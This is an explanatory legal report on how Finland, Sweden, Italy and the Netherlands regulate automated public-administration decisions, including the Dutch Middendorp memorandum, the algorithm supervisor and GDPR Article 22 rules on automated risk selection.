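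The bill went to the Constitutional Law Committee, which checks whether bills comply with the constitution before parliament votes. Its opinion, Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), accepted the aim of automating decisions but rejected most of the design. The committee considered automation unsuitable for decisions that require wide discretion. It also objected that the bill did not define which cases it covered, and that the limits the government had described appeared only in the explanatory notes. The committee accepted automation only for granting a request that affects nobody else, unless the government precisely listed the other situations in which officials had no discretion.

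The committee's strongest criticism was of the liability clause. Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, both under criminal law and for damages. The committee called it "artificial" to place this responsibility on a director general who runs the whole service, because it was unclear which act she would answer for when a computer had issued the decision without any human control of the case. The clause also implied that nobody else was responsible. The committee advised dropping the provision and preparing a general law, and asked the government to stop proposing separate rules for individual fields in the meantime. It added that the GDPR, written to protect personal data, was not a sufficient basis for automated decisions in public administration.

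Automation was already widespread by then. The same committee's later opinion on the general law, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, repeats the government's figures. The tax administration issued at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year. The social insurance institution Kela issued about 200,000 on matters such as stopping or adjusting basic unemployment allowance, 70,000 on stopping housing benefit and 130,000 on student benefits. Parliament's deputy ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who both supervise public authorities, had found that the procedures at these two bodies lacked the necessary legal basis, according to Förvaltningsutskottet's *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd*, the Administration Committee's report on the bill.

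The Finnish government responded in 2022 with a general bill, which it presented to parliament as the national legal basis that the GDPR requires. In January 2023 the Constitutional Law Committee approved the part on administrative procedure with some remarks. It found the part on information management so unclear that parliament could not pass it as an ordinary law without changes. Parliament changed both parts, and the president signed the two acts on 23 March.

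| The committee's objection | What parliament enacted |
|---|---|
| Automation does not suit wide discretion (2019) | A computer may decide if no circumstance needs case-by-case assessment, or if a person has already made that assessment |
| Responsibility fell on the director general alone (2019) | Authorities name the people responsible for quality assurance and for quality control and errors, and somebody approves the rules as lawful |
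| "Algorithm" had no definition (2019) | Decisions follow "processing rules" that a natural person has drawn up in advance |
| Lawfulness depended on the authority's own prior assessment that a case needed no discretion (2023) | The test is whether the case itself needs such an assessment |
| "Documentation" had no content (2023) | The documents must show how the authority prevents discrimination, investigates the case, hears the person and gives reasons |

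*Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), which amended Finland's Administrative Procedure Act from 1 May 2023, sets the conditions for automated decisions. These conditions allow a person and a computer to share one decision. For example, a caseworker at a benefits agency could establish that an employer reported March twice, and the computer could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

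The claimant must also be able to ask for a free review, which a computer may not decide. The authority does not have to guarantee such a review if it grants the original request in full and nobody else is affected. This is reasonable for most of the 9,500 claimants whom the benefits agency pays, but less helpful to a claimant who asked for too little, because the law treats her request as granted in full. In tax law, *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) makes an exception, allowing a computer to decide a taxpayer's request for review if, for instance, the taxpayer supplies new information and the request succeeds.

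The Administration Committee relied on a free review by a person to satisfy EU law. It concluded that parliament had more freedom to choose safeguards because a statute would authorise the decisions, and that the review fulfilled the right to human involvement in the process.

The second act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), sets the rules on responsibility. Before an authority starts making automated decisions, it must formally decide to do so, give reasons and publish the decision on its website. For at least five years it must be able to show which rules determined the outcome of a particular case and at which stages a person took part. Public employees who carry out these tasks are subject to the criminal liability of officials. If the benefits agency's system misread every duplicated month, the claimants could find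 out who had approved the rule as lawful, which would not have been possible under the 2019 bill.

The Administration Committee wrote that the requirement in practice excludes self-learning AI as a source of the rules, although AI may assist the person who prepares a case. According to official slides on the government's project site Hankeikkuna (2023), the law does not restrict assistive automation and does not cover other stages of a case.

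The Constitutional Law Committee had noticed this gap. It observed that authorities program the criteria that select cases for a person to examine, and that profiling leads them to treat some cases differently. It asked the Administration Committee to consider whether to regulate these stages too. The Administration Committee replied that it knew of no urgent need to do so, and that parliament could consider the matter later, along with the EU's AI regulation. The learned score that selects the benefits agency's 500 claims therefore falls outside the reform.

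Finland's Ministry of Justice reads current law as barring an authority from settling a case with an AI system that works more or less autonomously. Finland may soon loosen this rule, as Prime Minister Orpo's government programme promises to enable automatic decisions made with AI. *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025) sets up a study of the legal conditions for this, covering each stage from the opening of a case to the decision. The study runs until the end of 2027, with an interim report due by the end of 2026. An earlier project found that authorities had few concrete plans to use AI in decisions.

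### Sweden: a general permission

The Swedish government proposed a new Administrative Procedure Act in *En modern och rättssäker förvaltning* (Regeringen, 2017), and the act has applied since July 2018. Section 28 allows an official to take a decision alone, several officials to take it jointly, or an authority to take it by automated means ("automatiserat"). Authorities don't need a special statute for each type of decision, and the section contains no condition about discretion, the kind of algorithm or a named person.

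The general rules of the act continue to apply and protect claimants in the same way whether a person or a computer decides. Authorities must investigate a case properly, let a party respond to material that matters and give reasons for decisions that affect someone significantly. A party who disagrees with a decision can appeal. An agency that cut benefits because of a model's score would have difficulty meeting these rules, since a score of 0.8, for example, does little to explain the decision.

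Municipalities needed their own rule because the Local Government Act governs who may take decisions on a municipal committee's behalf. A government inquiry, SOU (2021), proposed letting these committees automate decisions. According to its press release on Regeringen's site, the inquiry wanted to exclude procurement, decisions that nobody can appeal, and decisions that courts review only for legality. Regeringen's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), the bill that followed, allows municipalities and regions to delegate certain decisions to an "automated decision function", provided that the Administrative Procedure Act applies in full to the case and no other law prevents it. The Riksdag's Constitutional Committee supported the bill in Konstitutionsutskottet's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, and it became law the same year.

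Unlike the Finnish approach, the Swedish one does not require legislators to describe a technology that will change. But a single word in a statute does little to ensure that anyone checks the system. Magnusson Sjöberg's *The Swedish Administrative Procedure Act and Digitalisation* traces the legal development and the proposals of an inquiry on legal digitalisation to amend the act further. The 2021 inquiry covered automated decisions at the social insurance, transport and tax agencies, and a review by the national audit office. The auditors had found in 2020 that automation made the agencies more efficient, but that they controlled and followed up the decisions poorly. A Finnish agency would have to name someone to control and follow up its automated decisions.

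Section 28 may also fall short of EU law, because it contains none of the safeguards that Article 22 requires of an authorising statute. Sweden has to rely on the rest of the act and on other statutes for these. The Finnish committee thought general data protection rules were not enough for automated administration, which suggests that the two neighbouring countries see the problem differently. Austria may follow Sweden, since a draft in the papers of Parlament Österreich would add fully automated written decisions and applications by chatbot to the general procedure act.

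### Italy: a person decides and the system supports

In Italy, judges defined the human role before parliament did. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had requested, and nobody could explain why. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on such a case in April 2019 (judgment no. 2270). It accepted automation for large numbers of standard cases but treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to know the rule and a court must be able to review it in full.

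In December 2019 the Council of State went further (judgments nos. 8472 to 8474). It drew three principles from EU law: people must be able to know how the algorithm works, the algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision, and it must not discriminate. Under the second principle, the process must include a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated result. The judges saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to cases without discretion, the line that section 35a draws in Germany. In Italy, an algorithm may therefore help with a discretionary decision if a person can overturn its result.

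Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025. Article 14 lets public administrations use AI "in funzione strumentale e di supporto" (as a tool and in support of their decisions). They must respect the authority of the person making the decision, who "resta l'unica responsabile" (remains the only one responsible) for the measures and procedures concerned. They must also ensure that people can know how the AI works and trace its use. Article 15 reserves for judges every decision on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule.

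The law uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A decision tree for a housing grant would therefore come under the Council of State's principles rather than Article 14. The benefits agency's machine-learning model comes under Article 14, so a caseworker has to take the decision.

Article 14 does not state how much time, information or training the human overseer needs. She could have thirty seconds per file and a screen that opens with "high risk", yet still be the only person responsible and, as Green warned, take the blame for a system somebody else bought. The Finnish reform instead puts responsibility on the people who wrote and approved the rules. The Council of State's requirement that the overseer be able to refute the result may help claimants more than Article 14, because a court can examine whether she was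 able to do so.

### The benefits agency in five countries

The table applies the five laws to three practices. The agency already pays 9,500 claims without checking them and sends 500 to caseworkers who can see the score. It might also start letting the model cut payments by itself.

| Country | Pay the 9,500 automatically | Let the model cut payments | Let the score guide a caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
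| Germany | Yes, with a legal basis and no discretion; under the social code, if nothing calls for an official | No, since a probability does not establish an overpayment | Outside section 35a |
| France | Yes, with notice and without sensitive data | Only with a model that the agency controls and can explain, and that does not revise itself | Yes, with notice |
| Finland | Yes, if human-written rules settle the payment | No | Yes |
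| Sweden | Yes | Section 28 does not prevent it, but benefits law and the GDPR may | Yes |
| Italy | No, if an AI system takes the decision | No | Yes, and this is the form Article 14 prescribes |

The answers in the last column depend on whether the caseworker really decides. Finland's act covers decisions that no natural person "reviews and approves". A caseworker who confirms a proposed cut in thirty seconds has approved it, so the agency may think the act does not apply. Under the EU regulators' test, however, the cut is still solely automated and needs a statute to authorise it. The Finnish act cannot authorise it, because the proposal came from a learned model rather than from rules a person wrote. A German agency in the same position would lack the legal provision that section 35a requires. In France, the decision would be void if the letter did not mention the algorithm.

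An agency whose human review is only a formality therefore risks more under these laws than under the GDPR alone, since it has usually not prepared to meet the conditions for full automation. But someone has to show that the review was a formality. Finnish authorities must record the stages at which a person took part, which would help a claimant's lawyer, although the record need not show how long the person looked at the file.

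The first column also has a weakness. Most of these laws treat the 9,500 payments as harmless because the claimants got what they asked for, but the model also determined which claims no official would see. A mistake in that selection can lead to years of overpayments that the agency later reclaims. Germany's tax code requires officials to examine a random share of returns in full, which gives them a chance of finding such mistakes. Finland requires a named person to be responsible for monitoring the quality of automatically decided cases, but lets the authority decide how many to review.

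## What did a Dutch MP propose in 2019, and how did the government respond?

The German, French, Finnish, Swedish and Italian laws mostly regulate individual decisions. In 2019 Jan Middendorp, a Dutch MP for the liberal governing party VVD, proposed a way for society to keep track of algorithms in general, whoever used them. The cabinet agreed with him in broad terms but rejected most of his specific requests. No committee had formally debated the proposal by the end of 2020, and a successor withdrew it in 2022. Eight months later, the government was setting up an algorithm supervisor anyway, inside the existing data protection authority.

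Middendorp used an *initiatiefnota*, a memorandum that lets a member of the House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer) put forward a plan without drafting a bill. Its covering letter, Middendorp's *Geleidende brief* (2019), is dated 29 May 2019. He asked the House to support asking the minister for legal protection to work with colleagues on four matters: cooperation on algorithm policy, public awareness, tools that help people protect themselves online, and supervision. A task force would work out the details of the supervision.

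### Reports on results instead of checks on code

Middendorp explained algorithms with kale mash, a Dutch winter dish. A cook follows a recipe to turn potatoes and kale into something people digest more easily than the raw ingredients. Middendorp was most interested in the effect on people. He thought a hospital patient whose treatment stops should be certain that a doctor decided this and not a computer. He also thought a woman who misses out on a government job should be certain that no mechanism deep in the software selects only men.

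A supervisor can check an algorithm before, during or after its use. Some municipalities wanted to check every algorithm in advance, including those of other organisations, and to make permits for small businesses depend on the result. Middendorp, who refers to Amsterdam in a footnote, considered this plan unworkable because there are too many algorithms, nobody can list every outcome beforehand, and a self-learning system may change its rules after the inspection. He added that politicians would have to revise the algorithms after every election.

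The point about elections is weak, since new councils often change permit conditions. The other points are stronger, but they apply only to checking every algorithm before launch. Middendorp wanted to select algorithms by risk, and the same method could have been used to choose a few for a check before launch. He didn't discuss that option, although the cabinet later came close to it with its impact assessment.

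The MP modelled his proposed system on financial reporting. Organisations would report on their high-risk algorithms, the possible risks to people, their internal controls and the algorithms' results in the same yearly cycle as their accounts. Outside parties such as accountants would monitor them. A public supervisor would enforce the reporting, and intervention would be possible in extreme cases.

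Suppose the benefits agency had to report in this way. Of its 10,000 claimants, 1,500 are single parents. The model sends 200 single parents to caseworkers, along with 300 of the other 8,500 claimants, so single parents face a check nearly four times as often. Caseworkers find errors in 30 of the 200 files (15%) and in 120 of the 300 (40%), which suggests that the model overrates the risk for single parents. An inspector reading the code might miss this, because the model could have inferred family type from other data. The yearly figures would make it obvious if the agency broke them down by family type, which Middendorp's list of topics did not require. Even then, 170 single parents would already have gone through a check that found no errors.

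Middendorp did not want to force organisations to publish their code either. He thought full transparency could endanger security and privacy, expose trade secrets and help people get round the rules, and that it would achieve little with AI. He preferred "meaningful" transparency, in which people learn that an algorithm was involved, what the decision is based on and, in simplified form, how the algorithm works. For government decisions, he cited a 2017 ruling of the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, to support the view that courts can already annul a computer-generated decision if the authority does not make it understandable.

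Middendorp wanted relief for small firms because he feared that European rules for large technology companies would also apply at once to hundreds of thousands of small businesses. He thought lawmakers should distinguish between a multinational and the corner bakery. He did not specify whether small firms would report less or not at all. Size is also a doubtful measure of harm, since a company with three employees can sell screening software to hundreds of employers.

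The best-known idea was an online "passport". Someone with a green passport would accept the terms of all services that use algorithms. A yellow passport would mean refusing certain algorithms, and a red one every algorithm that uses personal data. People would state their preference once instead of clicking through cookie notices and user agreements on every site. Middendorp acknowledged that a red passport could shut its holder out of many innovative services.

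### What the other parties asked

Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019) lists the questions that five parties put to Middendorp that September. His own party was pleased and mostly asked how he would raise awareness. The others welcomed his effort but were less positive about the plan.

The Christian democratic CDA, a coalition partner, asked whether "human grip" meant that people should always keep a right to human intervention if they want it and, if so, why the memorandum did not include that right. Middendorp quoted Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, but none of his requests would have given a claimant the right to talk to a person. An organisation could have filed perfect reports every year without employing anyone to review decisions.

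The CDA also asked what Middendorp meant by an algorithm, since his broad definition covers nearly every digital system, and whether the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already did the work of his new supervisor. It doubted that the plans would cost nothing. This was slightly unfair, because Middendorp had written that supervision could require staff, though he expected a small organisation. The Socialist Party (SP) asked how a small organisation could supervise an endless number of algorithms, and whether it would need its own algorithms to do so.

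The social-liberal D66, also in the coalition, saw data as the memorandum's main omission. An algorithm trained on skewed or outdated records can discriminate even if the algorithm itself is sound. Reports on results would partly meet this objection, because they show a skewed outcome whatever its source, as with the single parents, but they would not show the agency which records to correct. D66 also asked what would happen to an organisation that failed to report, and why Middendorp wanted three layers of supervision when one independent authority might be enough.

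The Green party, GroenLinks, worried about who would write the simplified explanation, because a company could leave out the information an expert needs to find discrimination. It also asked whether the relief for small firms would exempt them from having to put people above computers. The SP went further on transparency. It doubted whether competition should outweigh equality at all, and asked who would have to prove that information was commercially sensitive. It also asked how people could complain about an algorithm if they did not know that one had decided their case.

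The passport divided the parties from its author more clearly than anything else:

- **D66** asked whether companies could turn away people with a certain type of passport.
- **GroenLinks** doubted that the choice was free if refusing algorithms meant losing the service.
- **The SP** thought that people who refuse should not lose access to services or websites.

The system gives people a real right to refuse only if companies must accept red passports, which would require them to build a version of their service without personal data. If companies may reject red passports, the system mostly reduces the number of clicks people have to make. Middendorp's memorandum leans towards letting companies reject them, in the hope that smaller competitors will serve the people who hold them.

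His answers to these questions are hard to find. The cover page of the official report of the exchange, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), lists a letter of 10 June 2020 with replies from the memorandum's author. But the replies printed under that heading come from the cabinet and concern the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, the forerunner of the AI Act. This looks like a clerical error. In a debate that December, Middendorp said the cabinet had answered many of the House's original questions about the memorandum very well, which suggests that he felt little need to defend the details himself.

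### The cabinet's reply

The minister for legal protection and two state secretaries replied on 20 April 2020 in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020). They wrote that they largely agreed with the solutions Middendorp proposed, and addressed each of his requests.

| Middendorp's request | The cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
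| A national partnership on algorithms | Partly in place, through the Dutch AI Coalition and a new platform on AI, public values and human rights |
| A knowledge centre for public authorities | No single centre, but several networks for sharing knowledge |
| Telling people when an algorithm played a part | Yes, through guidelines for public bodies and possibly legislation later |
| Teaching about algorithms | Part of the planned revision of the school curriculum |
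| Quality marks and "algorithm checkers" | Welcome, but they need widely accepted standards first |
| A survey of four foreign countries | Under way; one country had replied |
| One setting for online consent | No |
| A separate supervisor | Not for now |
| A reporting duty for companies | Not yet |
| A task force on supervision | The cabinet would explore it and decide around the summer |

The cabinet mostly accepted the requests for discussion and education, many of which it was already carrying out. It rejected or postponed those that would have imposed a new duty or added a new supervisor.

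#### No separate supervisor

The cabinet relied on a study by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners and argued that a new supervisor would overlap and compete with existing ones, above all the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and that there were no gaps in the existing supervisors' tasks serious enough to justify a new one.

The overlap would have been real. Someone refused a loan because of a score could have had to deal with the data protection authority, the financial markets authority and the algorithm supervisor, each seeing only part of the case. The second reason is weaker, and the cabinet undermined it in the same letter by pointing out, when it rejected the passport, that not every algorithm uses personal data. A city could, for instance, use neighbourhood statistics to decide where to send inspectors. Data protection law does not cover such a model if it uses no personal data, even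 though its output may determine which residents get a visit.

Middendorp had listed the existing supervisors, from competition to media, and wanted them to keep their powers. He wanted someone to oversee the areas that fell between them. Better coordination could achieve much of that without a new organisation, and the cabinet promised to discuss closer cooperation with the supervisors. It also said it would ask the government's own auditors whether they could check algorithms regularly.

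#### An assessment instead of a duty to notify

In earlier motions, MPs had asked for a duty to notify the authorities of algorithms with far-reaching effects. The cabinet offered to develop an algorithm impact assessment instead. Organisations would assess the risks of an algorithm, could consult the relevant supervisor beforehand, and might have to publish the result.

The cabinet's proposal went further than Middendorp's in one respect, because an assessment makes an organisation think before it starts, while his reports would come afterwards. But a notification also tells outsiders that the algorithm exists, and without a list nobody can see who has skipped the assessment. The Netherlands Court of Audit later found gaps in both the ministries' lists and their risk assessments. A duty to notify would probably have had problems too, since a ministry cannot report algorithms it has lost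 track of, but those problems would have been discovered sooner.

#### No general consent

The cabinet had three objections to the passport. First, the GDPR requires consent to be informed and given for a specific purpose, but a green passport would cover many kinds of algorithms, used by many organisations for many purposes. Organisations would still have to inform people each time, so the passport would save less effort than it seemed. Second, Dutch and European law had no separate rules for algorithms. People's rights came from other fields, such as data protection and administrative law, which apply whatever method of analysis is used. Third, organisations often don't need consent even when they use personal data. Public authorities, for instance, usually rely on their public task.

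The objection about specific consent is valid for green passports but not for red ones, because a person can refuse everything without knowing the details of each case. The GDPR lets people using online services object to some uses of their data through an automated signal. The cabinet could have dropped the green passport and kept the red one as a standing objection. The third objection would still have limited its use, because a benefits agency working under a statute could keep scoring the claims of people with red passports, even though these are the decisions where a refusal does people the most harm.

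#### Rules for companies and the role of standards

The cabinet did not want the Netherlands to set extra rules for companies, because many business processes cross borders. It said the EU should make any further rules that proved necessary. It added that a Dutch supervisor for companies might conflict with the free movement of personal data, since firms offering algorithms in the Netherlands would face extra rules and an extra supervisor.

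This is a reasonable argument for a small country with an open economy, and it fits Middendorp's wish to spare small firms. But it meant delay, as the cabinet expected in June 2020 that a concrete European proposal would come in early 2021, and the AI Act followed only in 2024. The free movement argument is weaker than the one about borders, because the cabinet wrote only that a conflict was possible, and much would have depended on whether the supervisor applied new rules or only collected information.

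Middendorp and the cabinet disagreed about whether mandatory reporting should come before specific rules. Middendorp thought lawmakers knew too little about algorithms to write good rules, so organisations should report first. The cabinet held that compulsory reporting made no sense without specific norms to report against. Both positions are coherent, but the cabinet's left it with few sources of information about companies. It planned to see how its guidelines worked for public bodies before considering them for business, and a government department's experience with a benefits model may reveal little about how a bank or a recruiter uses algorithms.

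Middendorp had also asked where European and where national standards were needed. The cabinet wanted Dutch expertise to contribute to internationally harmonised standards "that do justice to European values and norms", and named ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, as an example. It did not want a separate Dutch set or a patchwork of standards. "Harmonised" here means uniform across countries; it does not have its legal meaning under the AI Act.

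That position involves some tension, since ISO's members come from all over the world and have no duty to follow European values. The cabinet did not explain what it would do if an international standard fell short of them. It agreed that the government should take an active part in developing standards, but listed only modest steps. It would follow the work closely and complete an overview of standards for companies and authorities. The interior ministry was also having researchers turn human rights into design principles for AI developers, and the economic affairs ministry was commissioning a way to certify good data management.

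The cabinet also thought that quality marks could not make much progress without accepted standards. A mark for "responsible AI" means little if every issuer defines the term differently. One of Middendorp's tools for citizens therefore came to depend on committees of technical experts, whose work national governments can influence but not control. According to a paper of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the cabinet later referred to its reply to Middendorp when it promised to promote its position on AI in Europe.

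### Does the GDPR ban black boxes?

Middendorp wrote in his memorandum that Article 12 of the GDPR does not allow "black box" algorithms, whose outcomes nobody can trace to their origin. He added that, together with Article 22, this also rules out algorithms that use AI or no longer permit human control. If correct, this reading would have made much of the debate unnecessary.

Article 12 obliges organisations to give people information in a concise, transparent and intelligible form. It concerns the explanation, not the choice of model, and contains no such ban. Middendorp quotes a sentence as if it came from the article, but it does not appear there, and his footnote cites a 2018 letter from the minister about transparency. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether a person really makes the decision, not on the technique used.

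A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a controller that cannot explain its model breaks the law if it lets the model decide alone. This seriously limits some uses, but controllers can still use black-box models wherever a person makes the decision.

The cabinet did not adopt the claim. In its reply to Middendorp in the Tweede Kamer papers, it called neural networks a risk because their output is not always easy to explain. In its guidelines, it asked public bodies, as a starting point, not to use algorithms too complex to reasonably explain. A month later the minister wrote, in answers to the Tweede Kamer, that the exact degree of transparency always depends on the context of the analysis and its intended result. Neither statement would have made sense if the GDPR already banned opaque models outright.

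The exchange about the white paper supports the same conclusion. GroenLinks agreed with the Commission that the law had gaps on transparency, explainability, traceability and human oversight, and welcomed the cabinet's admission that such gaps existed. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. Middendorp wanted the Netherlands to make the most of AI, and he proposed reports on results partly because the code of an AI system reveals little. If the law already excluded such systems, there would have been no results to report.

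### From task force to project group

The cabinet missed its summer deadline and decided on the task force on 15 October 2020, in a second letter under the same heading, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020). It had identified five motives for the proposal in the memorandum and Middendorp's speeches: policy was fragmented, and the government organised itself inefficiently, moved too slowly, did not look far enough ahead and made too little use of outside knowledge.

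The government concluded that it did not need a large new body because existing consultation bodies had developed well and enough organisations were advising it. An interdepartmental working group on AI had prepared the review within the consultation structure that ministries already used for digital policy, the same structure Middendorp had found inadequate. The conclusion may still be right, but an outside reviewer might have been less satisfied.

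The cabinet did admit that ministries lacked a shared view of the open policy questions and did too little to tackle them together. It therefore set up a project group of civil servants to draw up a public agenda for policy and research on algorithms. The first topics were whether algorithms needed further rules, how to develop their supervision, who checks the supervisors, and how to measure an algorithm's quality. Outside experts could contribute through round tables and commissioned studies but would not be members of the group, whereas Middendorp had wanted the task force to bring together public and private knowledge.

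The cabinet expected to have a model for assessing how algorithms affect human rights in the first quarter of 2021. It also planned to evaluate its guidelines that year before deciding whether to make parts of them compulsory. The Court of Audit was to publish its study of government algorithms in January. The study came out that year and is the source of the finding about incomplete lists. That finding raised a more basic question than the project group's question about supervision, namely which algorithms there were.

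Middendorp was content. In the committee debate of 10 December 2020, he called the project group "a task force, let me call it that" (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2021). He asked how companies and non-profit organisations would have a say, and whether results would be ready for the coalition talks after the March elections.

Other MPs were less patient. Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks asked for a binding human rights test, a specialised algorithm supervisor and a ban on self-learning algorithms in government tasks. Kees Verhoeven of D66 asked why there was so little progress on the "algorithm watchdog" and whether the House had ever dealt with Middendorp's memorandum. Middendorp conceded that it had not in the formal, "old-fashioned" sense, because no committee had debated it, but said it had come up in nearly every debate on digital policy for months. The chair thought he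 remembered a decision to set up a committee and asked the clerk to look it up.

A formal debate would have allowed MPs to table motions on the memorandum and vote on them. Without one, the cabinet could answer the plan point by point, and the House never chose between the cabinet's version and Middendorp's.

After Middendorp left the House, his fellow party member Queeny Rajkowski took over the memorandum and withdrew it in a letter the Speaker received on 22 April 2022. The letter, *Brief van het lid Rajkowski houdende overname en intrekkeing van de initiatiefnota* (Rajkowski, 2022), gave no reason. The withdrawal may have been purely administrative, since Middendorp had left the memorandum unfinished and the European Commission had by then proposed the AI Act, which overtook much of his plan for companies.

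The idea of a supervisor had returned by 22 December 2022, when the state secretary for digitalisation set out how to organise the "algorithm supervisor" in a letter listed in Tweede Kamer (2023). Within a year, this was the name of a directorate of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that coordinates work on algorithms. An agenda of the Eerste Kamer lists a letter of 21 December 2023 about expanding it.

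The arrangement avoids the competition with the data protection authority that the cabinet had feared from a new organisation in 2020, and it gives a team the specific task of looking across fields, as Middendorp had wanted. In July 2023 the directorate published a report on algorithm risks in the Netherlands, intended as one of a regular series. The regulator writes these reports, whereas under Middendorp's plan the organisations using the algorithms would have reported on themselves.

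How much credit he deserves is uncertain. D66 and GroenLinks had also been pressing for a supervisor, and the childcare benefits affair strengthened the case for one. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), senators from five parties, ranging from GroenLinks-PvdA to the far-right PVV, took up the July 2023 report that November, and all had questions.

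## Does selecting people for a check count as a decision in Dutch law?

Dutch lawyers have argued since late 2023 about whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software selects a tax return or benefit claim for checking, even though nobody has lost any money yet. If selection is a solely automated decision that significantly affects people, a tax or benefits agency needs a specific statute to authorise it. Otherwise, a later check by a person is enough, provided that the check is real. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, regards selection as a decision, but one that usually affects people too little for the prohibition in Article 22 to apply.

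### SyRI and the question the court left open

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague declared the legislation behind SyRI non-binding, relying on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects private life. The court held that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person concerned. It left open whether such a report was an automated decision under the GDPR, because Article 8 was enough to decide the case.

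SyRI had a legal basis, but Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM*, published in the law journal Nederlands Juristenblad, that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk of fraud. It also gave no information about the algorithm or the risk indicators. It did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves. A statute that merely permits risk selection would therefore fail in court, regardless of what Article 22 requires.

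### The state advocate's warning

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA that a credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it, which made the open question urgent. The finance ministry asked the state advocate, the law firm that advises the government, whether the same applied to the ministry's selection tools. In March 2024 the firm answered that automated selection for an extra check could probably affect a person significantly, but stressed that there was little case law.

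That answer left agencies without a legal basis. Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR contains a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, meant for cases where a human would add nothing, such as granting child benefit. The legislature deliberately kept profiling out of this exception, because profiling judges individuals by the negative traits of a group, which they may not have. Profiling would need its own statute in each field, and according to Çapkurt no field had one. The state advocate's reading would therefore have made all risk profiling by Dutch public bodies unlawful. MPs asked for a list of the algorithms that might be illegal, and in April the state secretary for taxes asked the data protection authority for a second opinion.

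### The authority's advice

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens replied on 10 October 2024 and agreed with the state advocate on two points out of three. It agreed that many of the tax administration's selection rules are profiling. A rule may, for example, pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. It also agreed that selection is a "decision", a term it applies to any choice by a computer system that has consequences for an individual. Dutch readers easily misunderstand this, because the Dutch text of the GDPR uses *besluit*, which in Dutch administrative law means a formal decision such as a tax assessment. The authority thought "act" or "choice" would have been clearer.

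The disagreement is about the third point, whether selection affects people significantly. The authority thinks that it normally does not. People the software selects may have to send extra documents, wait longer and go through an ordinary check, but anyone who files a tax return or applies for money can foresee that. A higher chance that the agency will discover an error is not significant either. An unannounced home visit that follows automatically from the selection is significant, and so is a risk label that an agency shares with other authorities or that keeps causing intrusive investigations.

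An agency may therefore select people automatically without a specific statute, but only under five conditions:

1. It has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. It examines periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
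5. The person can find out about the selection.

An agency cannot meet the first two conditions just by reviewing its list of criteria. Selection rules should rest on relevant, validated statistical research, and the results can over-represent a group even when no single criterion looks suspicious. If nobody can properly test the criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, the agency may not use them, because a person who suspects discrimination could not substantiate it in court. This restriction may affect learned models more than any other part of the advice does.

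Under the third condition, the official must know how the selection rule works and check whether its assumption holds in the case. For a first-time homeowner, the official must check whether this person made the mistake that others often make. The Netherlands Court of Audit came across an agency that hides the reason for a flag from its staff so that they start with an open mind. Such an agency would seem to have trouble meeting this condition.

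The authority's wording of this condition has since changed. In 2024 it required human intervention before any "consequences". In the main part of a letter to the tax administration in August 2025, it wrote "significant consequences", although an annex to the same letter kept the old wording. The difference matters for small steps, such as automatically sending a selected claimant a request for payslips, which would break the condition as first written but would probably meet the later version.

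The fifth condition requires agencies to tell people why the system selected them, at the latest when announcing the formal decision. The explanation can be more abstract if the details would undermine supervision.

#### Two routes for a tax return

The authority applied this to income tax. Software runs every return through a set of selection rules and, if none is triggered, issues the assessment without human involvement. The assessment has legal effects, so Article 22 applies to it. But it is based on the figures in the return and not on the taxpayer's profile, so the authority considers it a decision without profiling, which Article 40 permits. Article 40 leaves each agency to devise its own safeguards, so it lacks those the GDPR requires. The authority considers that part of the article invalid and relies instead on the General Administrative Law Act (Awb), which gives people a right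 to reasons and a way to object.

If a return triggers a rule, an official examines it before the assessment. Article 22 does not apply to the assessment as long as the examination is meaningful.

The first route can harm a taxpayer who forgot a deduction, because a profile is part of the reason nobody opened the return. The authority partly addresses this problem. It thinks agencies should automatically protect themselves against errors and also detect signs that people have made errors to their own disadvantage. This would help those who claimed too little among the 9,500 claimants whom the benefits agency pays without a check.

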